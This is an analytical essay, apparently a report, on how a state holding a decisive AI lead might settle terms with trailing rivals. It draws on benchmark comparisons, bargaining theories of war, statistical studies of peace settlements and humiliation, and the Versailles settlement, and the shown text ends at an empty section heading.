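# How a Leading AI Power Should Treat Its Rivals: Lessons from Past Settlements and Bargains

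## What a decisive AI lead would be, and why the rivals' response matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches the most competent humans in every kind of intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Companies in the United States and China are working towards both, and American officials commonly describe the effort as a race between the two countries. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Most of the public argument is about how to win. Fewer writers have asked how the winner should treat the losing countries, which would still have armies, scientists and, in some cases, nuclear weapons.

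In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks advocates of racing what the winner would do next. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. Its success would show every other government that AGI is possible, reveal much about how to build it, and give them a reason to hurry. While it led, the United States could hack the rival programmes, seek a United Nations ban and enforce it with air strikes on the Chinese mainland, license the technology to China to buy it off, or enjoy rapid growth until the rival systems arrive. Branwen suspects that governments would end up with some easier stopgap. Asking the new AI for a plan would not help if the government was unwilling to carry out any plan that would work.

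The essay's historical parallel is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. It began as an effort to beat Hitler to the weapon, but continued after it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. The bomb then gave the Soviet Union every reason to build its own, which it tested in 1949, four years after the first American test. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking Moscow before the Soviets had the bomb. Branwen grants that such a strike might in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but says it was never going to happen.

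A decisive AI lead would give its holder what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites his definition, which is superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough for its holder to bring about "complete world domination". Between states, this means a lead large enough for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all the others and to keep doing so. A state would have this advantage if its AI could disable every foreign nuclear arsenal and stop anyone from rebuilding one. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but lacked a decisive strategic advantage, since it could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe.

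A settlement is the lasting set of terms between a leading power and its rivals. The leading power may impose the terms, as the Allies did on Germany at Versailles in 1919, or negotiate them, as the nuclear powers did in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Revanchism is a state's policy of trying to reverse losses from an earlier defeat or settlement. Hungary, for example, tried between the world wars to recover the land it had lost under the Treaty of Trianon.

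### How far ahead the United States is

In December 2026 the United States leads by months, and the size of the lead depends heavily on the test. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports the newest scores on the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles by combining many tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon have 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47.

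Six weeks earlier the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face for Chinese models?"; She Zongming, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis then expected it to narrow the gap between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones from 12 points to 3. It has dropped since then partly because Artificial Analysis changed its tests at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. American firms have also released stronger models. Qi finds the revision reasonable, arguing that a model should now be judged on long, difficult work, much of which older benchmarks missed.

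Several other comparisons from 2026 show near parity between the US and China. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's April summary (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

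Models with similar average scores can differ greatly in a particular skill. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In the same month, British and American government evaluators tested K3 on cyberattack, a skill with direct military use, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

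Time is a more useful measure of catching up than points. The research group Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In a later comparison, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, a category that Chinese firms lead, about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. The newest estimates suggest a longer lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its computing capacity abroad.

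Followers have thus matched each American advance within four to 14 months, partly by drawing on American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capability, which rests on its own chips, talent and data, from the capability it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). American firms can reduce this derived capability by guarding their models better, so the length of the lead depends partly on American policy.

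Qi describes another way the old pattern could break. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because AI now does much of the research. If the best models speed up work on their successors and distillation becomes harder, the follower could go from trailing by a steady delay to improving more slowly than the leader, and would fall further behind every year. Qi adds that the evidence does not yet show such a difference in speed.

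### Whether any lead could be decisive

The best-known case that an AI lead could be decisive is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The 1991 Gulf War shows what a much smaller technological lead can do. Aschenbrenner estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition lost 31 tanks and had 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead. The series argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

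Aschenbrenner extends the claim to nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would locate the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Swarms of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the weapons, and automated factories would produce thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. On this view, the United States should win first and then use its lead to set safety rules for everyone else.

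James Fearon, a political scientist, argues the opposite in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army, and nobody has a reliable defence against a state that has taken care to protect its arsenal. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear ones to auctions, in which the sides bid by accepting risk and a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

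To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that eliminates the enemy's arsenal or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both unlikely, for these reasons:

- **Complexity.** A disarming strike must destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. It depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions, so no planner, human or artificial, could reliably estimate the chance of success.
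- **Countermeasures.** The defender can multiply decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and choose between plans by tossing a coin in private. A cyberattack on those systems would probably disable them only for a time.
- **Other routes.** A perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that agents had smuggled into the country beforehand. Ukraine, as Fearon notes, smuggled the drones for its attack on Russian airfields deep into Russia.
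- **Delay.** A brilliant design for a weapon still needs factories, training and a great many decisions by people who disagree with one another.

The first reason is the hardest for Aschenbrenner to answer. He lists machines that might find submarines, but a president would have no way to know that they had found all of them, and one missed submarine could destroy several cities. Fearon's case is weaker on speed. Decoys and hidden weapons protect a state only if it deploys them in time, and Fearon concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's nuclear forces. The rush to restore deterrence would also create new dangers. Fearon's argument covers only states with well-protected arsenals, so a trailing rival without nuclear weapons would lack this protection.

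A separate doubt is whether the lead would be wide enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability as numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a decisive advantage would require a wide lead, and rivals have ways to keep it narrow, including imitation, sabotage and stealing models. Most experts rate the AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five would stop the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. An AI that improved itself rapidly could still open a wide gap, but it would also raise the risk that its makers lost control of it, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

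Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, expects a more uneven result. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, he divides the competition into separate contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, the spread of each country's technology and standards abroad, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the others. Kahl therefore thinks the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese firms gaining ground in cheap models for the rest of the world and in AI for machines and industry. The December scores show a wider gap at the frontier than Kahl's January article suggests, but they don't measure the use of AI in factories or its adoption abroad.

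Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, likewise calls the present AI world bipolar, and warns that self-improving AI could leave everyone else permanently unable to catch up with the two leaders. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom the Lowy Institute quotes, rejects the idea of a decisive advantage and does not see AI as a race with a clear end point.

### Why the response matters on each view

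If Aschenbrenner is right, the leading power could dictate terms for a short period. Its rivals could see that period coming, and their reasons to sabotage or attack its AI programme would be strongest just before it began. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival could refuse any terms that threatened its survival, however far behind it was in AI, so the leading power would need to offer terms that the rival preferred to resistance. In Kahl's two-power world, both sides would have things to trade and shared risks to manage for a long time.

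Doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage also changes the incentive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with a simple game between two states, in which only the order of the payoffs matters. On the racers' assumptions, a state that races alone gets 4, two states that both hold back get 3 each, two that both race get 2 each, and a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the other state does. They then lower the payoff of a joint race to 1, because of its dangers, and the payoff of racing alone to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate. If both states are holding back, neither now gains by racing. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. A state that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it gets 1 instead of 0 if the other races.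 With these payoffs, restraint is stable only while each state trusts the other to hold back.

Governments will make these choices based on what they believe about AI, which may be far from the truth. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even if a disarming strike is technically unrealistic, fear that a rival will soon be able to launch one could lead a government to attack first. Mueller's remedies include stronger defences, threats of retaliation, and inducements, such as shared technology, that make the existing situation more attractive than an attack. A settlement after an AI lead would have to rely largely on such inducements for any rival that the leading power could not disarm.

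Past settlements are the main evidence on which inducements and penalties have worked, but the losing or weaker side's position differed greatly between cases. Each comparison should consider whether the rival had lost a war, whether foreign troops occupied it, and whether it still had the means to resist. Germany in 1945 had been defeated and occupied, and had no forces left. The Soviet Union during the Cold War had not been defeated or occupied, and it had thousands of nuclear warheads. A China that trailed in AI would start out much closer to the Soviet position.

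## Why a weakened rival fights, races or cheats: the theory and its tests

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. If both governments could foresee how a war would end, they should prefer to agree on roughly that result beforehand and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Political scientists call the question of why they fight anyway the inefficiency puzzle of war. The same puzzle applies to arms races and broken agreements, which can also leave both sides worse off than a deal that held.

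*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard answer, which has two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is private information. Governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their enemies do, and they have reasons to hide or exaggerate both. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of beating Russia at 50% if Japan attacked at once, while Russia's leaders believed that they would almost certainly win. Japan could not correct them by explaining its plan, because revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work. A state with a secret AI weapon would have a similar problem, because showing a rival a new cyberattack, for instance, would tell the rival which flaws to repair.

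Better information does not always bring peace, however. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in the standard models of private information, a fully informed government would always rather buy off an opponent than fight, no matter how large the concession. But in the 1930s Britain made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it found out. Ignorance also does not easily explain long civil wars, since after a few years each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do.

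### The commitment problem

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. He illustrates it with two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly may be killed.

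The commitment problem that matters most for a trailing rival is the one that leads to preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know that nothing would make the rising state keep its promise once it was dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

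Neither side in this account needs to be greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon argues that the declining state may attack even if it expects no invasion, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power, which would let Russia press harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked them. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. A rival trailing in AI might likewise expect the leading power never to invade and still fear decades of dictated terms on trade, territory and its own form of government.

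Fearon's model has a rising state, A, and a declining state, B. In every period A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ from the next period onwards. B attacks now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Here c_B is B's one-time cost of war and δ is the discount factor, the present value of one unit received next period. B bears the cost once while the winner keeps the prize forever, so a very patient state in this model would fight over almost any decline.

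Powell makes war more expensive by letting it destroy a fraction, d, of the prize permanently. If both states are very patient, the declining one attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the coming shift in the chance of victory. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. A nuclear war between the United States and China would probably pass that mark, so by this formula even a decisive shift in AI would not make one worth starting. Cheaper challenges are more of a worry. Sabotage, theft of models and secret development destroy much less, and a smaller expected shift could justify them.

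The same mechanism explains some surprise attacks, because a state that waits gives its enemy the chance to strike first. It also explains disputes over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Powell shows that in each case fighting becomes rational when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. A slow decline is therefore less dangerous than a fast one of the same total size.

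Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most such large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, such as starting a nuclear weapons programme, and that economic growth is usually too slow to cause them. If the other side can see the programme, it can threaten to attack and so deter it. The danger comes from programmes the other side might fail to see, since it may then attack on suspicion. Advanced AI development fits this description well, because much of the decisive progress could happen inside a few companies or government laboratories.

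*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that private information and especially the commitment problem create a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops it. The size of that risk depends on how sure the rival is about what is coming and how much a war would destroy, and Fearon's argument alone can't determine either.

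### A simplified version

A simplified version of these models is enough to compare settlements. Two states divide a good worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region or the income from a new technology. The settlement gives the rival a share, s. If the rival challenged the settlement, it would win everything with probability p and otherwise get nothing, and the challenge would cost it c in every period. A challenge is therefore worth p − c per period on average, and while p stays constant, the settlement holds as long as

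s ≥ p − c

The rival can challenge the settlement in several ways, which differ in their chances of success and in the losses they bring. Suppose that war offers a 0.3 chance of success with losses of 0.3, an open race a 0.3 chance with losses of 0.15, and a secret programme a 0.25 chance with losses of 0.05. Subtracting the losses from the chances gives values of 0, 0.15 and 0.2. Giving the rival a share of 0.1 would prevent war, but the rival would cheat. If inspections added an expected penalty of 0.15 to the secret programme, its value would fall to 0.05, and the rival would race openly instead. A stable settlement would then have to give the rival at least 0.15, compared with 0.2 without inspections. Better inspection cannot reduce the required share below the value of the rival's next-best challenge.

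**Preventive war.** Now suppose p, the rival's chance of winning, changes over time. It is 0.5 today but will drop to 0.1 in the next period and stay there. The cost c is 0.1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, so a good that yields 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. Fighting now gives the rival 0.4 per period, or 4 in total. If the leading power offers 0.5 today, the rival still needs 3.5 from the future. A share of s in every later period has a present value of 9s, so the rival needs a believable promise of about 0.39 in each later period.

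Both sides would gain from this deal. The leading power would receive 6 in total, compared with 4 from a war. But once the rival's chance has dropped to 0.1, fighting is worth nothing to it, and the leading power could cut the rival's share to zero without provoking a challenge. Giving the rival more today can't make up for this, because even the whole good is worth only 1. Under Powell's more generous assumptions, the leading power can credibly promise anything up to the point where it would itself prefer to fight. That limit is 0.2 per period here, which raises the best credible offer to 2.8, still less than the rival would get by fighting.

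The result changes if the same total shift in power happens gradually. If the rival's chance falls by 0.05 per period, from 0.5 to 0.1 over eight periods, the leading power could keep the peace by giving the rival 0.85 in the first period, 0.8 in the second and so on down to 0.5 in the eighth. The rival receives each concession while it is still strong enough to demand it, so it doesn't have to trust a distant promise. A leading power whose AI lead grew over a decade would have time to make such concessions, but one whose lead grew within months would have to rely on promises.

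**Revanchism.** A settlement can also fail because the rival recovers. Suppose the leading power sets the rival's share at 0.1 at the peak of its own power, when the rival's chance of success is only 0.1. A challenge would use up 0.1, so it is worth nothing to the rival, and the settlement looks secure. The settlement starts to fail when the rival's chance passes 0.2. At 0.4, a challenge is worth 0.3, three times the rival's share.

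Giving the rival a share of 0.3 from the start would have produced a settlement that survived this recovery, but the leading power would have given up an extra 0.2 in every period, including those when the rival was too weak to object. It could keep that 0.2 while the rival was weak by imposing harsh terms first and relaxing them later. In the standard models, a well-informed leading power would relax them as the rival recovered, since it loses less by conceding than by fighting. But it must notice the recovery in time and accept the loss, and the concession must not strengthen the rival enough to bring the next demand. Powell finds that small concessions are usually safe, while one that suddenly changes the chance of victory can cause a war. Access to AI services might raise a rival's share without changing its military prospects much, but a large shipment of advanced chips would probably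 raise both.

The condition suggests four ways to stabilise a settlement. The leading power can raise the rival's share. It can give the rival more to lose from a challenge, either by threatening penalties or by providing benefits that a challenge would end. It can hold down the rival's chance of success, as the Allies tried to do by limiting the German army at Versailles. It can also make its promises of future shares believable, for example by accepting outside guarantees or giving up some of its own power. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours gain as well, which reduced the neighbours' reason to attack before the balance shifted.

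Holding a rival down requires continual military spending, which Powell treats as a separate cause of war. Suppose the leading power must spend g on its forces in every period to deter a challenge, and that victory would end the threat for good. Suppose too that the rival's share equals its chance of winning, and that war costs the leading power c per period. If g exceeds c, the leading power does better by attacking, so permanent containment can give the stronger side a reason to start a war.

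### How long past settlements have lasted

Most of the statistical evidence suggests that settlements dictated by one side last longer than those negotiated by both, the opposite of what we would expect if leniency kept the peace. *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict* (Quackenbush and Venteicher, 2008) examined the peace that followed 2,973 militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. It used survival analysis, which estimates how different conditions raise or lower the risk of an event, here a new dispute, as time passes. Imposed settlements were the most stable, which supported a 2003 finding by Quackenbush and Paul Senese.

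One explanation is that an imposed settlement leaves the winner satisfied, so peace requires deterring only the loser. A negotiated settlement may leave both sides wanting more, so peace then requires deterring both. Another possibility is that the terms had little effect. A state can usually dictate terms only to a rival too weak to resist, and such a rival might have stayed quiet under generous terms too. In the simplified model, a low p makes almost any share acceptable.

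Quackenbush and Venteicher partly address this objection by including each dispute's outcome, such as victory or stalemate, in the same analysis. The outcome had no significant effect on how long peace lasted, so the stability of imposed settlements does not simply reflect who won. But a dispute's outcome is only a rough guide to the loser's prospects over the following decades, and many of the disputes were much smaller than a world war or a struggle over superintelligence.

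The terms may still need to fit the balance of power. Suzanne Werner's 1999 article *The Precarious Nature of Peace* found that peace after wars between states was more likely to fail when their relative power changed, as the revanchism example predicts. Cease-fires brought about by outside pressure also fail significantly more often than others. Cease-fires in general last longer when the battles have consistently favored the same side, probably because both sides then expect a similar result from another war.

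A victor can go further and replace the loser's government. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) studied every period of peace that followed a cease-fire between states from 1914 to 2001, and found that peace lasted longer when the victor ended the war by imposing a new government. The effect faded over time if that government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. E-International Relations cites Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945 as examples, and notes that imposed regime change kept the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers.

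These results concern wars between states, but regime change often brings violence within them. According to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, more than 40% of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. Imposing a new regime also normally requires defeating the other state first, which nobody could do to a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal. The strongest result in this literature is therefore of little use to a leading power dealing with China or Russia.

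For such a rival, the design of the agreement is more relevant, but the evidence on its effect conflicts. Using data she had collected on cease-fires, Virginia Page Fortna found that stronger agreements made peace last longer, even after allowing for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how powerful each side was. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long peace lasted. Lo and colleagues expanded her data and found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted.

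Both could be partly right. After a victor has replaced the enemy government, the details of the cease-fire may matter little, and the wars that ended this way include some of the largest since 1914. When both governments survive, they need inspectors and buffer zones more. Selection effects make it hard to measure how well agreements work in either case. Governments tend to write the strongest agreements after the wars that are most likely to restart, which would make strong agreements look less useful than they are. Imposed settlements would look more useful than they are, because victors impose them on the weakest losers.

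Researchers also disagree about what counts as a settlement. *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?*, the proposal for a data project funded by the US National Science Foundation, argues that existing studies record whether states negotiated, when they should record whether the states resolved the issue they were fighting over. It also argues that studies confined to wars miss many successful settlements of smaller conflicts. The proposal identified 416 negotiated settlements after militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, and the project would record the terms of each. If the criticism is right, negotiated settlements may look weak partly because studies have counted talks that settled nothing.

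*From conflict to cooperation*, a later doctoral dissertation from the University of Missouri, finds that negotiated settlements risk dissatisfaction and renewed conflict, but prevent conflict better when the former enemies form an alliance. Enemies that become allies may have been on better terms to begin with. The result still fits the model, since an alliance could give the rival more benefits from the settlement and more confidence that those benefits will continue.

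### Humiliation and lost status

The condition s ≥ p − c assumes that a rival cares about what it gets, not how it gets it. Other scholars argue that states also fight to recover lost standing, sometimes at a material loss. Barnhart (2020), in *The Consequences of Humiliation*, argues that states that suffer a humiliating event become more likely to use aggression to restore their image in their own eyes and others'. They also seek advanced weapons at higher rates than other states in similar positions. Leaders can have domestic reasons to keep the memory of the humiliation alive, and the effects may last for decades or even centuries.

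One could add humiliation to the model as a deduction, h, from the rival's share, so that the settlement holds while s − h ≥ p − c. If h is 0.1, the recovered rival in the revanchism example needs a share of 0.4 instead of 0.3, so a leading power could concede less by avoiding insults. This assumes that a humiliated state turns on the state that humiliated it, which the evidence suggests is uncommon among major powers.

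The main test is Barnhart's 2017 article, *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression*. Barnhart started with 891 changes of territory between 1816 and 2000, and separated coerced losses, which a state suffered under force or threat, from voluntary ones. After exclusions, such as losses during the world wars and losses that ended a state's existence, 105 coerced and 140 voluntary losses remained. Barnhart then took pairs of states year by year and measured how often one tried to take territory by force or threat. States that had suffered a coerced loss in the previous 20 years did so in 0.68% of these observations, compared with 0.21% for other states.

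The raw figures show a threefold difference, but aggressive states may both lose and seize more territory than peaceful ones. Barnhart therefore compared each pair of states at times with and without a recent coerced loss. The odds that a state would try to gain territory were roughly 1.54 times as high after such a loss. Voluntary losses had no significant effect, which suggests that coercion matters more than the loss itself.

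Comparing each state's behaviour in the 20 years before and after a loss gave a less certain result. With only 35 usable cases, attempted gains were 18.9% more likely after a loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For great powers the increase was 48% and statistically significant, but there were only ten cases. In another check, Barnhart excluded states that had already tried to take territory in the previous ten years and again compared each pair of states with itself over time. The effect was no longer significant, although this test used almost 96% fewer observations than the same test without the within-pair comparison. The evidence for a link is reasonably good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

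Of the 126 attempts that major powers made after a coerced loss, 118 were against third parties and only eight were against the state that had taken their territory. France, for example, lost Alsace and Lorraine to Germany in 1871, then moved against Cochinchina in 1874 and Tunisia in 1881. Barnhart argues that a great power has the most to lose from a second humiliation, so it prefers to prove itself against a weaker opponent.

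This may help reconcile the research on humiliation with that on imposed settlements. Quackenbush and Venteicher measured whether the same two states fought again. A harsh settlement could keep the peace between victor and loser while making the loser more dangerous to its neighbours. The victor would then consider the policy a success even though it had endangered other states. If a leading AI power forced terms on a major rival, the absence of a direct attack would be weak evidence that the rival had accepted them.

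*The Consequences of Defeat* (Barnhart 2021), a later study, complicates this reconciliation. It found that states that had fought and lost, whether or not they lost territory, were more likely to start disputes than states that had won, drawn or not fought at all. They did so against both the victors and third parties. The two studies measure different things, since a dispute can be far smaller than an attempt to seize land. A defeated state might harass its conqueror while saving any serious expansion for weaker targets. Defeated states may also start more disputes because the issues that caused the original war remain unresolved.

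A country can be humiliated without a military defeat. A review published by ISSF, a forum for research on international security, describes Barnhart's account of how Germany acquired its first African colonies. Britain refused to take seriously a German request concerning Angra Pequeña, in what is now Namibia, and Otto von Bismarck responded by colonising it, along with Togo and Cameroon. The introduction to an ISSF discussion of Barnhart's book connects its themes to a more recent case, the Russian government's claim that invading Ukraine was justified because the West had taken unfair advantage of a great power's internal troubles to expand into its sphere of influence. Such statements are hard to interpret, because a government that wanted territory for other reasons could use the same language.

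Jonathan Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016) comes closest to the case of a rival that has lost a technological race without losing a war. It finds that countries are more likely to start wars and other armed disputes when other states give them less standing than their material power would lead them to expect. A trailing rival in AI might keep its territory, its army and most of its economy while losing much of its say over how the world uses the technology. Renshon's result suggests that such a rival could value a formal role in setting the rules, apart from any material benefits. It does not show how much material benefit a leading power could withhold in exchange for that role.

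## Punishing and disarming a defeated rival: Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles is the standard example of a harsh peace that led to another war. After defeating Germany in the First World War, the Allies took territory from it, disarmed it and charged it for the damage. Twenty years later Germany invaded Poland. The treaty is also a useful precedent for capping a rival's AI research, because the Allies kept inspectors in Germany for seven years to check what its factories and army were doing. In terms of the condition s ≥ p − c, the Allies reduced Germany's share (s) and relied on disarmament to keep down its chance of overturning the settlement (p).

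### Two earlier settlements with France

After beating Napoleon at Waterloo in 1815, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia charged France 700 million francs and stationed up to 150,000 troops there at French expense. They had asked for no indemnity a year earlier, but toughened their terms after Napoleon came back and much of France rallied to him. France borrowed the money, and the troops left in 1818, two years before the treaty's deadline. The victors also admitted France to their consultations as a great power. France did not fight any of them again until 1854, when it joined Britain against Russia.

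In 1871 the new German Empire demanded an indemnity of five billion francs from France and annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine. The economist Clifford Thies puts the indemnity at about a quarter of France's annual GDP. France raised most of the money through two bond issues and later covered their cost with trade surpluses. The last German troops left in 1873, as soon as France had finished paying.

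The loss of territory had no such end date. Revanchism takes its name from the French desire for *revanche*, or revenge. France never attacked Germany to recover the two provinces, but it allied with Russia in the 1890s and made their return a war aim once Germany had declared war in 1914. The 1919 treaty returned them to France to redress, in its words, "the wrong done by Germany in 1871" (Valka.cz, *Section V. Alsace-Lorraine*).

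In both cases France knew what it owed and could get rid of foreign troops by paying. Germany had neither advantage in 1919. The Allies waited two years to set the total it owed, and they planned to withdraw from the Rhineland, in western Germany, in three stages after five, ten and 15 years, provided that Germany had carried out the treaty.

### The terms imposed on Germany

Germany lost an eighth of its territory and a tenth of its population, some of whom were not ethnic Germans. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Versailles, Treaty of* (2021), Germany also lost half of its iron ore supply and a quarter of its hard coal production.

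The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. It abolished conscription and the General Staff, the army's central planning body, and banned tanks, poison gas and submarines. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) also lists a ban on an air force and the demilitarisation of the Rhineland.

When Germany objected to these limits, the Allies described them as the "first steps" towards a general reduction of armaments, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*. The Allies never agreed on comparable limits for their own armies. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, argues that linking Germany's disarmament to a general reduction did much to create the sense of injustice with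 which Germany later justified rearming.

Article 231 caused even more resentment. In it Germany accepted responsibility, along with its allies, for the loss and damage from a war that their aggression had imposed. Germans called it the war-guilt clause, although it does not contain the word "guilt". *Section I.—General Provisions (Art. 231 to 244)*, from the U.S. State Department's annotated edition of the treaty, explains how this reading arose. The drafters wanted a broad statement of liability, which Article 232 would narrow to civilian damage, so that French and British voters would accept less than the full cost of the war. The German delegation's translation made Germany the "author" of the losses, which suggested blame. Austria and Hungary signed the same wording and did not treat it as an admission of guilt. The Allies did not correct the German reading, partly because they believed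 that Germany was guilty.

In April 1921 the Reparation Commission, the Allied body that handled the claims, set Germany's total debt at 132 billion gold marks, or about $33 billion. Thies estimates that this was roughly twice Germany's annual GDP. Allied experts knew that Germany could not pay it, as Sally Marks explains in *The Myths of Reparations* (1978). They divided the debt into three series of bonds. The A and B bonds together were worth 50 billion marks, which the experts thought Germany could pay. The C bonds made up the other 82 billion, and the Commission would issue them only if Germany was already paying enough to cover them. Marks argues that the C bonds were mainly meant to mislead the Allied public into thinking that Germany still owed the full amount.

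The figures in Marks and in the State Department's notes shrink at every stage:

| Stage | Billion gold marks |
|---|---|
| Claims that the Allies submitted by February 1921 | 266 |
| Official debt, April 1921 | 132 |
| A and B bonds | 50 |
| Total credited to Germany by the end of reparations | about 20.6 |

About 7.6 billion of the final figure dates from before May 1921, and most of that was credit for state property that Germany had handed over, such as the Saar coal mines. According to the Evening Post's *Reparations* (1932), the German government claimed in February 1932 that it had paid £1,700 million more than the Commission had recorded, because the Commission had undervalued German deliveries.

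Even the smaller, realistic debt was heavy. *Allied Reparations Policy, 1918-1923* puts the annual payments at two billion gold marks plus roughly another billion from a 26% charge on exports, when German net national product was 40 to 42 billion. Germany would have had to pay about 7% of its output every year. The A and B bonds alone came to about 1.2 years of output, nearly five times France's relative burden in 1871. The Allies also chose to publicize a figure more than twice what they expected to collect, which increased German anger without bringing in any more money.

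### What the inspectors found

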